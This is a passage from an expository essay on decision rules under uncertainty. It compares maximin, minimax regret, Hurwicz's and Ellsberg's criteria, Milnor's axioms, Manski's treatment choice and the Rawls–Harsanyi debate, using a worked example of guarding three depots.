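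For the budget, suppose t could be anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent. However the budget is split, a strategic attacker does at least as much damage as one who follows the forecast, so the expected loss is highest at the largest t. The defender should therefore plan for 40 per cent, which is above the threshold of 3/13, and choose (35, 5, 0). A defender who can rule out any t above 20 per cent should choose (10, 30, 0). The advisers' disagreement matters only because one of their estimates is above the threshold.

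### Less than the full worst case

Planning for the highest t may seem too cautious when most of the evidence points to a lower one. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by an average of its best and worst outcomes, weighted by the decision-maker's optimism. Here, giving equal weight to an option's expected losses at t = 5 per cent and t = 40 per cent is the same as planning for a t of 22.5 per cent. This is just below 3/13, so the defender should choose (10, 30, 0).

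Hurwicz's original rule applies directly to outcomes, without probabilities, which can lead to odd choices. At the depots, a defender who follows the rule and gives the best outcome a weight above one-third would choose (30, 0, 10). This raises the worst damage from 25 to 30 just to make the best case, an attack on C, harmless.

The rule also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst. Spending 10 units each on A and C leaves damages of (50, 30, 0). Spending another 20 on B leaves (50, 10, 0), which is better if the attack falls on B and no worse otherwise, but the rule gives both options the same score. Maximin has this fault too. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains that the axioms behind Hurwicz's approach become inconsistent with one small addition, the requirement that people prefer an option that is better in one state and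 at least as good in all the others.

Ellsberg proposed a weighting that makes more use of the evidence. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of the expected result under their best estimate and the worst expected result that still seems reasonable, giving the best estimate more weight the more they trust it. Suppose the defender's best estimate of t is 10 per cent but 40 per cent is still reasonable. If they give the best estimate a weight of one-quarter, they act as if t were 32.5 per cent and choose (35, 5, 0). If they give it three-quarters, they act as if t were 17.5 per cent and choose (10, 30, 0).

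Ellsberg imagined a critic asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" The critic's point is that the estimate of 10 per cent should already take into account the chance that the true figure is higher. Ellsberg's decision-maker replies that the estimate is based on very little and would be good enough only "if we were betting with pennies". The critic is right that caution has a drawback, because if t really is 10 per cent, (35, 5, 0) does worse than (10, 30, 0) by 4.25 on average. If t is really 40 per cent, (10, 30, 0) does worse by 5.5. A defender who trusts the estimate should therefore choose (10, 30, 0). The decision-maker's reply is reasonable only if the estimate could easily have been very different.

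Ellsberg based the weighting on a 1952 idea from the statisticians J. L. Hodges and Erich Lehmann, which is easier to explain to whoever is paying for the locks. The defender sets a cap on the worst loss and then, among the options that respect it, chooses the one with the lowest expected loss on the best available probabilities. Using the original forecast as the best estimate, the results at the depots are:

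| Cap on the worst damage | Best split | Average on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | (0, 30, 10) | 12 |
| 50 | (10, 30, 0) | 13 |
| 40 | (20, 20, 0) | 16 |
| 30 | (30, 10, 0) | 19 |
| 25 | (35, 5, 0) | 20.5 |

Each unit by which the cap is lowered adds 0.1 to the average loss between 60 and 50, and 0.3 below 50. These rates also produced the thresholds of 1/11 and 3/13. But a defender with a definite t goes directly from a worst case of 50 to one of 25, while a cap allows compromises such as (20, 20, 0). The defender can also set a cap without judging the attacker's intentions, and may be able to work it out from the accounts. If a loss above 40 would close the business, the cap should be 40, even if nobody can agree on t.

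### The objection about changing one's mind

In 2009 the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that these ways of handling ambiguity lead to absurd behaviour when people make choices over time. In an example equivalent to theirs, a person facing Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls plans to bet on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Before betting, the person can find out for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, either bet wins. If it isn't, the choice is between red and black, and the person now prefers red because there might be no black balls. Someone who foresees this change of mind may refuse the free information to stick to the plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that people should be embarrassed by such choices and give up the preferences that produce them.

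Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that the person does not dislike information. They refuse to hear about the ball only because they cannot commit themselves to "black or yellow" beforehand, so they are weighing the value of information against the value of keeping to a plan. Siniscalchi concedes that a theory cannot allow every attitude to ambiguity, have people always carry out their plans, and have them ignore options they have already passed up. It has to relax at least one of these, and Siniscalchi sees no rule of rationality that determines which.

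This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but a defender who turns down free reports about the attacker is still worse off than one who can use them. How much worse off depends on how people revise a set of priors after receiving news. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, adds that many of the objections do not apply to several newer models.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics that the existing theories had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He suggests that a rational person should look for a robust choice, one that does reasonably well across the possible probabilities, rather than avoid ambiguity for its own sake. The maximin split is robust in this sense because its expected loss rises only from 20.5 to 25 as t goes from 0 to 1, while that of the forecast split rises from 12 to 60.

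The objection has little force against the budget decision. The highest t is the worst one for every split, so a defender who plans for it behaves like someone who believes it, and someone who believes it can use free information without difficulty. The problem arises when options have different worst cases. Suppose the defender could buy cameras that catch anyone who scouts the depots beforehand. The cameras would be most useful against a strategic attacker, so their worst case may be the lowest t, while the worst case for leaving A without locks is the highest. A defender who compares the two by their worst cases judges the cameras by one belief about the attacker and the locks by another.

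## Using minimax regret instead

Minimax regret compares each loss with the smallest loss available in the same state. It agrees with maximin, including on the odds for the die, as long as one guard could have stopped the attack whichever depot was attacked. The two rules can differ when some of the damage is unavoidable.

### A depot that nobody can protect

Suppose depot C now holds goods worth 40 in an open yard, so an attack there costs 40 wherever the guard stands. The defender draws lots between the other two depots and guards A with probability p:

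| | Attack on A | Attack on B | Attack on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60(1 − p) | 30p | 40 |
| Average regret | 60(1 − p) | 30p | 0 |

The worst average loss is at its minimum of 40 whenever p is at least 1/3. Under maximin, every p from 1/3 to 1 is therefore equally good, although the average loss from an attack on A falls from 40 to 0 over that range. Minimax regret does distinguish between these values. An attack on C causes no regret, because no posting would have helped there, so only the earlier problem with two depots is left. The answer is again p = 2/3, with a largest regret of 20.

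If C were worth 60 or more, every value of p would satisfy maximin, and even leaving the guard at home would not increase the worst-case loss.

A maximin defender can fix this by breaking ties in favor of the plan with the smallest second-worst loss. Among the plans with a worst loss of 40, that is again p = 2/3. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, gives axioms for a rule of this kind, lexicographic maximin, which compares the next-worst outcomes in turn until they differ. So this example alone is a weak reason to switch to regret.

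### Savage's charge of pessimism

Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, had a more serious complaint. He called maximin on plain losses "utterly untenable for statistics" because it can make people ignore evidence. His example is a person about to use a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1. Using the old one costs 10 in injuries if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound:

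| | Ladder is defective | Ladder is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from buying a new one | 1 | 1 |
| Loss from using the old one | 10 | −1 |
| Regret from buying a new one | 0 | 2 |
| Regret from using the old one | 9 | 0 |

Suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is right nine times in ten. If the ladder is defective, an owner who follows the test loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average. Buying a new one regardless never loses more than 1, so the maximin owner throws the ladder away whatever the test shows. Following the test has an average regret of at most 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, while buying regardless can have a regret of 2, so an owner who minimises maximum regret uses the test.

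Savage takes a second example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. A forecaster watches tosses of a possibly biased coin, then names a number g between 0 and 1 as a forecast of heads. The fine is (1 − g)² if the next toss is heads and g² if it is tails. If the forecaster names one half, the fine is exactly 1/4 whichever way the coin lands. Any other forecasting rule has an average fine above 1/4 if the coin is fair, so a maximin forecaster names one half even after 100 heads in a row. But a fine of 1/4 is unavoidable with a fair coin. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the fine for each possible coin, which leaves the squared gap between the forecast and the coin's true chance of heads. After 100 heads, the minimax regret forecast is about 0.95.

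Savage still concluded that minimax regret was "at best a rule of thumb". In the coin problem, most people would use the proportion of heads they had seen as their forecast. After 100,000 tosses, that method's largest regret is only 0.64 per cent above the minimum, and it does better than the minimax regret forecast whenever the coin's chance of heads is more than 0.04 away from one half.

Minimax regret, like maximin, ignores probabilities. Savage imagines an even-money bet, offered in the early 1950s, that American cars would no longer use internal combustion engines by 1970. Refusing the bet if it would win brings the same regret as accepting it if it would lose, so under the rule you would toss a coin, though almost anyone would have bet against the prediction. Savage found the rule acceptable when the largest regret is small compared with what could be lost by choosing other serious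 options. At the depots, the largest regret is 20 and the most anyone can lose is 60, which hardly meets that standard.

Savage maintained that minimax can ignore evidence only when it is applied to plain losses. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, proved that it can also do so when applied to regret. He first gives a case where minimax regret has this fault and maximin does not. He then considers people who can gather evidence before choosing between two final actions, and shows that for every table of losses or regrets with at least three states, some experiment makes the minimax rule as pessimistic as Savage feared.

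The depot example can show how evidence loses its value under minimax regret. Suppose the visitor is either a serious attacker, who may go to A or B, or a petty thief, who would take goods worth 15 from A if the guard were elsewhere. A lookout who charges 1 can recognise the thief but cannot tell where a serious attacker is heading. The largest regret, 20, comes from the serious attacker, and the lookout does not lower it. The fee would raise it to 21, so the defender does not hire the lookout, even if the visitor is almost certainly the thief.

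Parmigiani's theorem shows only that each table has at least one bad experiment, so someone using minimax regret may still make good use of most evidence. This happens in the ladder example, which has only two states. But Savage was wrong to think that switching to regret removes the problem entirely.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret has another fault, which maximin does not share. Suppose an attack may come by road or by river, and the defender must choose one fixed plan, without drawing lots:

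| Plan | Loss by road | Loss by river | Largest regret, X and Y only | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Y | 8 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Z | 20 | 0 | – | 20 |

With only X and Y available, a defender using minimax regret picks X. Adding Z lowers the smallest possible loss by river from 3 to 0, which raises X's largest regret to 10, so the defender switches to Y. The switch happens even though the defender doesn't choose Z and the losses from X and Y haven't changed. Maximin picks Y both times because Y's worst loss is 8 and X's is 10, with or without Z.

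Drawing lots reduces the effect but does not remove it. The best lottery gives X a probability of 8/15 before Z appears and 1/3 afterwards.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection. Savage compares the behaviour to telling a butcher that, since there are geese, you will have a duck instead of a chicken. Savage replies that nobody claims the rule finds the best option, and that the behaviour would not be strange in a group. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck after learning that it could have goose.

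That describes committees fairly, but it does not help a defender who has to spend money on locks. A contractor who sells Y could win the job by also offering Z, knowing that the defender will turn it down. The best argument for switching is that other people may judge the defender by what was possible. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends minimax regret to elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. If Z was available and the attack came by river, an inquiry will ask why the official lost 10 when the loss could have been zero. But then the official is minimising blame, which may not be what the public wants.

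The trouble goes further when the defender compares plans two at a time. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that the choices can then go round in a circle. Here is a simple case:

| Plan | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Loss in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Q | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| R | 30 | 0 | 10 |

If the only options are P and Q, the largest regret is 30 for P and 20 for Q, so the defender picks Q. For the same reason, the defender picks R over Q and P over R. A defender who agreed to pay a little for each improvement could pay three times and end up with the original plan. Under maximin, all three plans tie because each has a worst loss of 30.

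The same work gives a case where the option that minimises the largest regret does not minimise expected loss under any set of probabilities. For example, suppose one plan loses 6 in both of two states, while two others lose (0, 10) and (10, 0). The first plan's largest regret is 6, compared with 10 for the others, but one of the others always has an expected loss of 5 or less. Maximin has the same fault. Tossing a coin between the other two plans fixes it for both rules, because the expected loss is then 5 in either state.

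### What the axioms rule out

In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor compared rules for decisions without probabilities by asking which basic requirements, or axioms, each one meets. The table covers maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, and the rule of treating all states as equally likely:

| Axiom | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
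|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering: the rule ranks all the options on a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry: the labels of options and states do not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination: an option that is better in every state ranks higher | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity: tiny changes in the losses cannot make a ranking jump | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity: the unit and zero point of the losses do not matter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
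| Row adjunction: a new option does not change how the old ones rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Special row adjunction: the same, if the new option is not the sole best in any state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Column linearity: adding the same amount to every loss in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Column duplication: listing a state twice changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
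| Convexity: tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Adding plan Z violated row adjunction only because Z was the sole best plan against an attack by river. The open yard at C illustrates column linearity. Raising the loss from an attack on C by the same amount for every posting leaves the regrets unchanged, but it can change which postings maximin accepts.

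It would be convenient to have row adjunction, column linearity and column duplication together, but no rule can satisfy all three along with the basic axioms. The plans X (0, 10) and Y (8, 3) show why:

1. By column linearity, the defender can subtract 2.5 from both losses by river, which leaves X at (0, 7.5) and Y at (8, 0.5).
2. Now add a plan that loses (7.5, 0). On a list with only this plan and X, symmetry makes the two equally good, and by row adjunction they stay equally good when Y is on the list.
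3. The new plan is better than Y in both states, so X must be better than Y too.

X has the smaller total loss, 10 against 11, and the same steps always favour the smaller total. They therefore lead to the equal-probability rule, a result that Maskin reports as a theorem of Milnor's. But that rule's choice can change when the defender splits a state, as it did with the three gates at B. Listing the river twice makes the totals 20 for X and 14 for Y, so the rule now chooses Y. Anyone who wants to ignore both unavoidable losses and unchosen options therefore has to give up the column duplication condition.

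*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review, finds the arguments against minimax regret and equal probabilities strong enough to reject both as rules for making decisions under complete ignorance. It prefers Hurwicz's rule, citing a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz under which only an option's best and worst outcomes can matter. This recommendation is weak when the defender also cares about the outcomes in between.

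Stoye (2011) later gave a common set of axioms for the main rules and found that the axiom separating minimax regret from maximin is independence, a standard axiom of expected utility. Suppose a coin decides whether the defender's choice counts. If it does not count, the defender loses 20 by road and nothing by river, whichever plan they chose. Independence requires the defender to choose between X and Y as they would without the coin. With the coin, the average losses by road and by river are 10 and 5 for X, and 14 and 1.5 for Y, so maximin switches from Y to X. The coin halves every regret, so a defender who minimises regret still picks X.

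*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) compares the two rules. Minimax regret fully satisfies independence, but adding an option can change how it ranks the existing ones if the new option is the sole best in some state. Adding options never changes maximin's ranking of the existing ones, but maximin satisfies independence only when the part outside the defender's control adds the same loss in every state. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) suggests a use for regret's sensitivity to new options. If adding an option that someone doesn't choose changes their decision, that is evidence that they see the situation as ambiguous.

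Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in Milnor's argument for maximin. His proof assumes that the same range of outcomes is possible in every state. If an attack on C always caused a loss of 70, more than any loss at A or B, the defender could ignore C and take the worst case over A and B alone without breaking any of the axioms Milnor used to single out maximin. With the open yard, this gives the same odds as minimax regret, and the defender need not worry about options like Z.

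### Treatments and policies

Manski recommends minimax regret for choosing medical treatments and public policies when the data only narrow down their effects. Suppose 80 per cent of patients in a study received treatment A and 75 per cent of them survived. The other 20 per cent received treatment B and half survived. Nobody knows how the first group would have done on B, or the second on A. Without assumptions about that, the possible survival rates if everyone received the same treatment are:

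- for A, from 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, if none of the other patients would have survived on it, to 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, if all of them would
- for B, from 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9

Maximin assigns everyone to A, because A's worst outcome, 0.6, is higher than B's, 0.1. The largest regret from assigning everyone to A is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the largest regret from assigning everyone to B is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. But a health planner can also divide the patients. By Manski's formula, the share who should receive B is the largest regret from A divided by the sum of the two regrets, which is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7), or 30 per cent. The largest regret is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if B is better and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 if A is better. Manski argues for dividing patients because it limits the harm from either mistake.

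If the two groups of patients were alike, everyone should receive A, because 75 per cent survived on A and only 50 per cent on B. Manski replies that this assumption is rarely credible unless researchers assigned the treatments at random, since doctors may have given B to the sickest patients. Still, a planner who has some idea how the groups differ should use it to narrow the ranges before applying the rule. Here the ranges are so wide that the 30 per cent mostly reflects how little the planner was willing to assume.

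When the choice depends on a sample, regret in each state is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm from doing so. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), Manski uses this to criticise the standard way of judging clinical trials. Researchers usually allow a 5 per cent chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of missing one that is, however large the benefit. If a new drug would lower survival by 2 percentage points and a trial has a 5 per cent chance of favouring it, the regret is 0.1 points. If another drug would raise survival by 10 points and its trial has a 20 per cent chance of missing it, the regret is 2 points, which is 20 times as large even though both trials meet the usual standard.

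Manski would instead judge how informative a trial is by the largest regret it leaves. He now calls evidence-based medicine "a deeply ill enterprise", partly because of its attachment to these tests. His criticism of the tests is convincing, but it is not a reason to prefer minimax regret to expected utility, which also counts the size of each mistake. The advantage of minimax regret is that it doesn't require a prior probability for how well the drug works.

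Manski and two colleagues have also applied the rule to climate policy, where several dozen groups run different models and nobody can show which is best. The three researchers weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming under each model, then look for the policy whose largest regret across the models is smallest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reviews methods for such problems when the data come from a finite sample and even an unlimited sample would leave the best policy uncertain. Manski accepts that a policy chosen this way can be called only "reasonable", not optimal, and says the same of choices by maximin or expected utility.

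### Regret against a real opponent

Unlike a disease, an attacker wants to do damage, and has no reason to care how much of it the defender could have prevented. The budget of 40 shows what can go wrong. Even if the defender spends all of it at A, an attack there still does 20 units of damage, and regret leaves those 20 out. The regrets are therefore 40 − x_A at A, 30 − x_B at B and 10 − x_C at C, and the largest is smallest at (25, 15, 0):

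| Split | Largest regret | Worst damage | Average on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| (35, 5, 0), maximin | 25 | 25 | 20.5 |
| (25, 15, 0), minimax regret | 15 | 35 | 17.5 |

An attacker who can see the second split will target A and do 35 units of damage, 10 more than under maximin. Against the river, the second split lowers average damage by 3 units. A defender would choose the same split by capping the worst damage at 35 and then minimising average damage under the forecast. The split may be a sensible compromise, but the defender has chosen it without asking how likely a strategic attacker is.

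Column linearity is therefore a poor requirement against an opponent. Adding 20 to every loss at A changes nothing for a defender facing a river, but it changes where an attacker wants to go. The attacker's choice also matters at C, the open yard. An attacker who knows the odds will do 40 units of damage there as long as the defender guards A at least one time in three, so maximin correctly ties all the plans in that range. Guarding A two times in three is still a good way to break the tie, because it does no worse against this attacker and helps if the attacker cannot reach C or makes a mistake.

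Regret is more useful against an opponent when the defender is uncertain about something the opponent does not choose. In *Making the most of Our Regrets*, Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues apply it to rangers protecting wildlife from poachers. The rangers may not know how many animals live in each part of a park, and therefore what a successful poacher gains or what the park loses. Their program considers every combination of gains and losses within given ranges, predicts where poachers would go under each, and chooses the patrol odds that minimize the largest regret.

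The researchers based the predictions on a year of data on 2,352 poaching attacks in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. A model of perfectly rational poachers predicted the attacks very badly. The best of the 13 models they tried was a form of quantal response that accounted for patrols, animals and the distance poachers had to travel.

In their small example, rangers with one patrol divide their time between two sites. A successful poacher gains between 2 and 3 at the first site and between 5 and 7 at the second. A poacher who is caught loses up to 2 at the first and 9 or 10 at the second, and the rangers gain whatever the poacher loses. The rangers minimise their largest regret by spending 35 per cent of their time at the first site and 65 per cent at the second. That regret arises if the gains are really 3 and 5 and the penalties 0 and 10. Most poachers then go to the first site,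 and the rangers average −0.14. If the rangers had split their time 48 to 52, more poachers would have risked the second site, where catching one is worth 10. The rangers would then have averaged 2.06, so their regret is 2.20.

Nguyen and colleagues prefer regret to maximin because it gives less conservative patrols. Their method also avoids the mistake in the budget example, because the rangers calculate the poachers' response separately for each set of payoffs and apply regret only to the payoffs.

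The defender of the depots can do the same. Suppose the goods at B are worth either 30 or 40, the attacker knows which, and the attacker will hit whichever depot would suffer the most damage. The best split is (35, 5, 0) if B is worth 30, which limits the damage to 25, and (30, 10, 0) if B is worth 40, which limits it to 30. Maximin over both possibilities gives (30, 10, 0), where the damage never exceeds 30. Minimax regret gives (32.5, 7.5, 0), where the damage is 27.5 or 32.5 and the regret is 2.5 either way. A defender who can judge which value is more likely would do better on average by planning for that value, so the compromise is mainly useful when the defender can't judge this.

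## Using maximin where no adversary exists

If a river will flood one of the three depots and the defender has one flood barrier, under maximin the defender still puts it at A. But the river is not trying to do harm, so the defender needs a new reason to follow the rule, and Wald's appeal to ignorance is not enough. The best-known attempt to find a further justification comes from political philosophy.

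### An enemy who assigns your place

In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own wealth, talents, religion or social position. He called this imaginary situation the original position, and argued that the people in it would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair opportunities and, in a part called the difference principle, allows inequalities only if they improve the prospects of the worst off. Rawls argued mainly against the principle of average utility, under which society should maximize average well-being.

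Rawls said you would choose his two principles if your enemy were going to assign your place in society. An enemy would give you the worst place, so you would want the society whose worst place is best. But he denied that the people in the original position believe in such an enemy. They should not reason from false premises, and lacking information about their place is different from having false information. The comparison therefore only shows how the two principles resemble a maximin choice, and Rawls still had to explain why people without an enemy would be so cautious.

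He thought maximin was clearly a bad guide to most uncertain choices. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he listed three conditions that make it more reasonable:

1. The decision-maker does not know the probabilities, or has good reason to give estimates of them little weight.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the decision-maker can hardly accept.

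Rawls illustrated the rule with three decisions whose results, in hundreds of dollars, depend on circumstances that nobody controls:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Second | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Under maximin you take the third decision, which pays at least $500. This is sensible if $500 covers what you need and a debt of $700 would ruin you. You would also take it if you thought the circumstances equally likely and wanted the most money on average, because it averages $633 and the others $433 each.

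Rawls argued that the original position meets all three conditions. The people in it have no basis for estimating their chances of being rich or poor, and they do not even know what positions their society will contain. His two principles guarantee everyone a satisfactory minimum. The principle of average utility, however, might allow a society to restrict a small minority's religious freedom if the majority gained enough. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, stresses that Rawls did not simply assume that people would follow maximin, which Rawls said "would indeed have been no argument at all".

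### Harsanyi's two jobs

Harsanyi thought Rawls had chosen the wrong rule. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines that you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and you would have to fly there the next day.

| Choice | The plane crashes | The plane does not crash |
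|---|---|---|
| New York job | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| Chicago job | Dead | Excellent job, alive |

Under maximin you must stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that people who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

With expected utility, the answer depends on how likely a crash is. If dying counts as 0, the Chicago job as 100 and the New York job as 90, flying is the better choice when the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent. If the New York job counts as 99.99, flying is better when the chance is below one in 10,000, and airline travel is much safer than that.

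Harsanyi also argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if the candidate loses. Choosing the first bet implies that you think the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. In the same way, he said, people who follow maximin act as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, whether or not they think in those terms.

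The comparison with maximin is not quite right. Someone who follows maximin would take a sure $1 over either bet, because either could pay nothing. If $100 is worth 100 times as much to them as $1, turning down the first bet implies they put the chance of winning below 1 per cent, and turning down the second implies they put the chance of losing below 1 per cent. No single probability fits both choices, so they are not acting on a pessimistic belief about the election. They are still breaking the axioms behind expected utility, which Harsanyi would consider just as bad.

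The job example fails two of Rawls's conditions. Airlines keep records of crashes, so the probability of a crash is known, and the Chicago job is much better than the guaranteed one, so gains above the minimum matter a lot. The third condition holds, because death is hard to accept. The example also assumes you have no chance of dying in New York. If both jobs might kill you, maximin could not choose between them.

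Harsanyi argued that using maximin for every uncertain choice would be irrational. Rawls later wrote that he agreed and that the two of them had never disagreed about this. He had also tried to make the difference principle independent of the rule. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls calls maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things".

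In one of Harsanyi's examples about fairness, a society can use its spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to a very gifted person or to give a person with a severe learning disability training that would help only slightly. The difference principle favours the training, however small the benefit. Rawls replied that he meant the principle for the design of a whole society, not for small decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. In a postscript, Harsanyi answered that a country could face the same choice between hundreds of thousands of gifted students and hundreds of thousands of disabled ones.

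Harsanyi is right that the number of people makes no difference here. Rawls could have said that the second condition fails, because the gifted student has much to gain above the minimum, but then maximin would not support the difference principle in such cases. Rawls later accepted that the three conditions give the difference principle little support. He used them mainly to defend equal basic liberties, where they are more convincing because few people would risk losing their freedom of religion for a chance of a higher income.

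### Whether the conditions do the work

Harsanyi had a more damaging objection. He agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but said this happens only when the option it selects has the highest expected utility, or close to it. If so, Rawls's conditions just describe the cases where maximizing expected utility already leads to a cautious choice.

The flood barrier can test this. Suppose the business could easily absorb the loss of B or C, but losing A would close it. On a scale of harm, losing C counts as 1, losing B as 3 and losing A as 100. The last column uses the earlier forecast of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

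| Barrier | Flood at A | Flood at B | Flood at C | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| At B | 100 | 0 | 1 | 20.3 |
| At C | 100 | 3 | 0 | 21.5 |

Rawls's second condition holds because the harm with the barrier at A is never more than 3, which leaves little to gain from choosing another site. His third holds because either of the other sites risks closing the business. A is the best site under maximin and also, by a wide margin, under expected utility. When the losses were simply 60, 30 and 10, B had the highest expected utility under the same forecast.

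The defender also needs to know much less about the river. If the chance of a flood at C stays at 30 per cent, these are the chances of a flood at A above which expected utility puts the barrier there:

| Harm from losing A | Chance of a flood at A |
|---|---|
| 6 (twice the harm from losing B, as in the original losses) | 23 per cent |
| 100 | 2 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.2 per cent |

If losing A would end the business, the defender can therefore use a very rough forecast and need only be confident that the chance is above 2 per cent. When the losses are 60, 30 and 10, not knowing the probabilities is a poor reason to choose A, because losing A is only twice as bad as losing B and the defender has a lot to gain by protecting the right depot.

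Rawls's own discussion supports Harsanyi here. Rawls came to give the first condition a relatively minor role and based the argument mostly on the other two. He had also considered a choice between an option that pays 0 or *n* and one that pays 1/*n* or 1, in the same two circumstances. Maximin always selects the second option. When *n* is a million, this means giving up a possible million to guarantee at least a millionth. Rawls agreed that this becomes irrational at some point, and replied that real societies do not face such choices. But then maximin is reasonable because of the limits on the choices, since the rule itself does not distinguish a valuable guarantee from a worthless one.

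Rawls also accepted that one could describe his theory as maximising a utility function that is very steep below the minimum and nearly flat above it. He thought this was trivial, because a suitable function can represent any conception of justice. He cared about where the utilities came from. His would reflect what free and equal citizens need, while utilitarians usually start from people's actual preferences or satisfactions. This is a fair defence of his theory of justice but a weak one of maximin as a decision rule, because anyone with those utilities and rough probabilities could usually reach the same choice without maximin.

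The two rules still disagree when the chance of disaster may be below the threshold. Suppose hydrologists can say only that the chance of a flood at A is between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and the threshold is 2 per cent. Maximin puts the barrier at A, while expected utility gives no answer until the defender picks a single probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to justify concentrating on the worst case: disliking ambiguity, and so acting as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable, or giving worse outcomes more weight. Either could justify putting the barrier at A. But maximin would keep it there even if the defender learned that the chance of a flood at A was one in a billion, and neither justification requires that.

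Maximin also remains useful as a shortcut. Harsanyi accepted it as an approximation in the study of taxes because it lets economists avoid many difficult comparisons between different people's well-being. If maximin put the best top rate of income tax at 50 per cent, he expected the rate that maximizes average utility to be slightly lower. Rawls thought looking at the worst outcomes helps people see which interests they could not give up. Neither use requires treating maximin as a principle of rational choice.

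A better argument for the rule applies when several people have to agree. Peres (2021), in *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate*, contrasts Rawls's maximin with Harsanyi's version of the original position, in which everyone assumes an equal chance of being anyone in society. Peres argues that people with little information can agree on maximin because it is simple. But assuming equal chances is simple too. That assumption is also easier to defend for a society than for a flood, because people are natural units to count, whereas a list of flood sites can include B once or three times.

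Rawls had another argument that depends on agreement. The people in the original position choose principles permanently, and they must honestly expect to be able to keep to them. They can't plan to recover from a loss later, as a gambler can, so they should not accept terms they could not live with. This is a good reason to avoid the worst positions that average utility might allow. It does not apply to the owner of the depots, who has made no such promise and can move the barrier next year.

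### From Rawls to the precautionary principle

Environmental threats can seem to fit Rawls's conditions well. Scientists may be unable to say how likely a disaster is, and the disaster may be much worse than the cost of preventing it. The strong form of the precautionary principle says that if we cannot rule out serious harm, we must take serious measures to prevent it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several motives for such principles. Some people want to avoid repeating past failures to act on early warnings, some are concerned about nature, health or future generations, and some think precaution is the rational way to choose under uncertainty.

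The philosopher Stephen Gardiner developed this last idea in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He argued that people should take precautions under maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats are realistic. This makes the principle much more selective. An expensive ban on a useful chemical would fail the second condition, because people care about what they would give up, but a cheap measure against a realistic disaster could meet all of the conditions.

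*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's judgements about typical environmental cases. It argues that a handful of precautionary practices from navigation match those judgements better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. For example, a captain who slows down in fog and carries spare fuel is taking two different precautions, neither of which is a weaker version of the other. The objection is persuasive against the idea that all precaution follows one rule, but less persuasive against the narrower claim that maximin is reasonable when Gardiner's conditions hold.

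A more practical difficulty is that most precautions make a disaster less likely without making it impossible. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives an illustrative choice between two climate policies. These are the results for future people:

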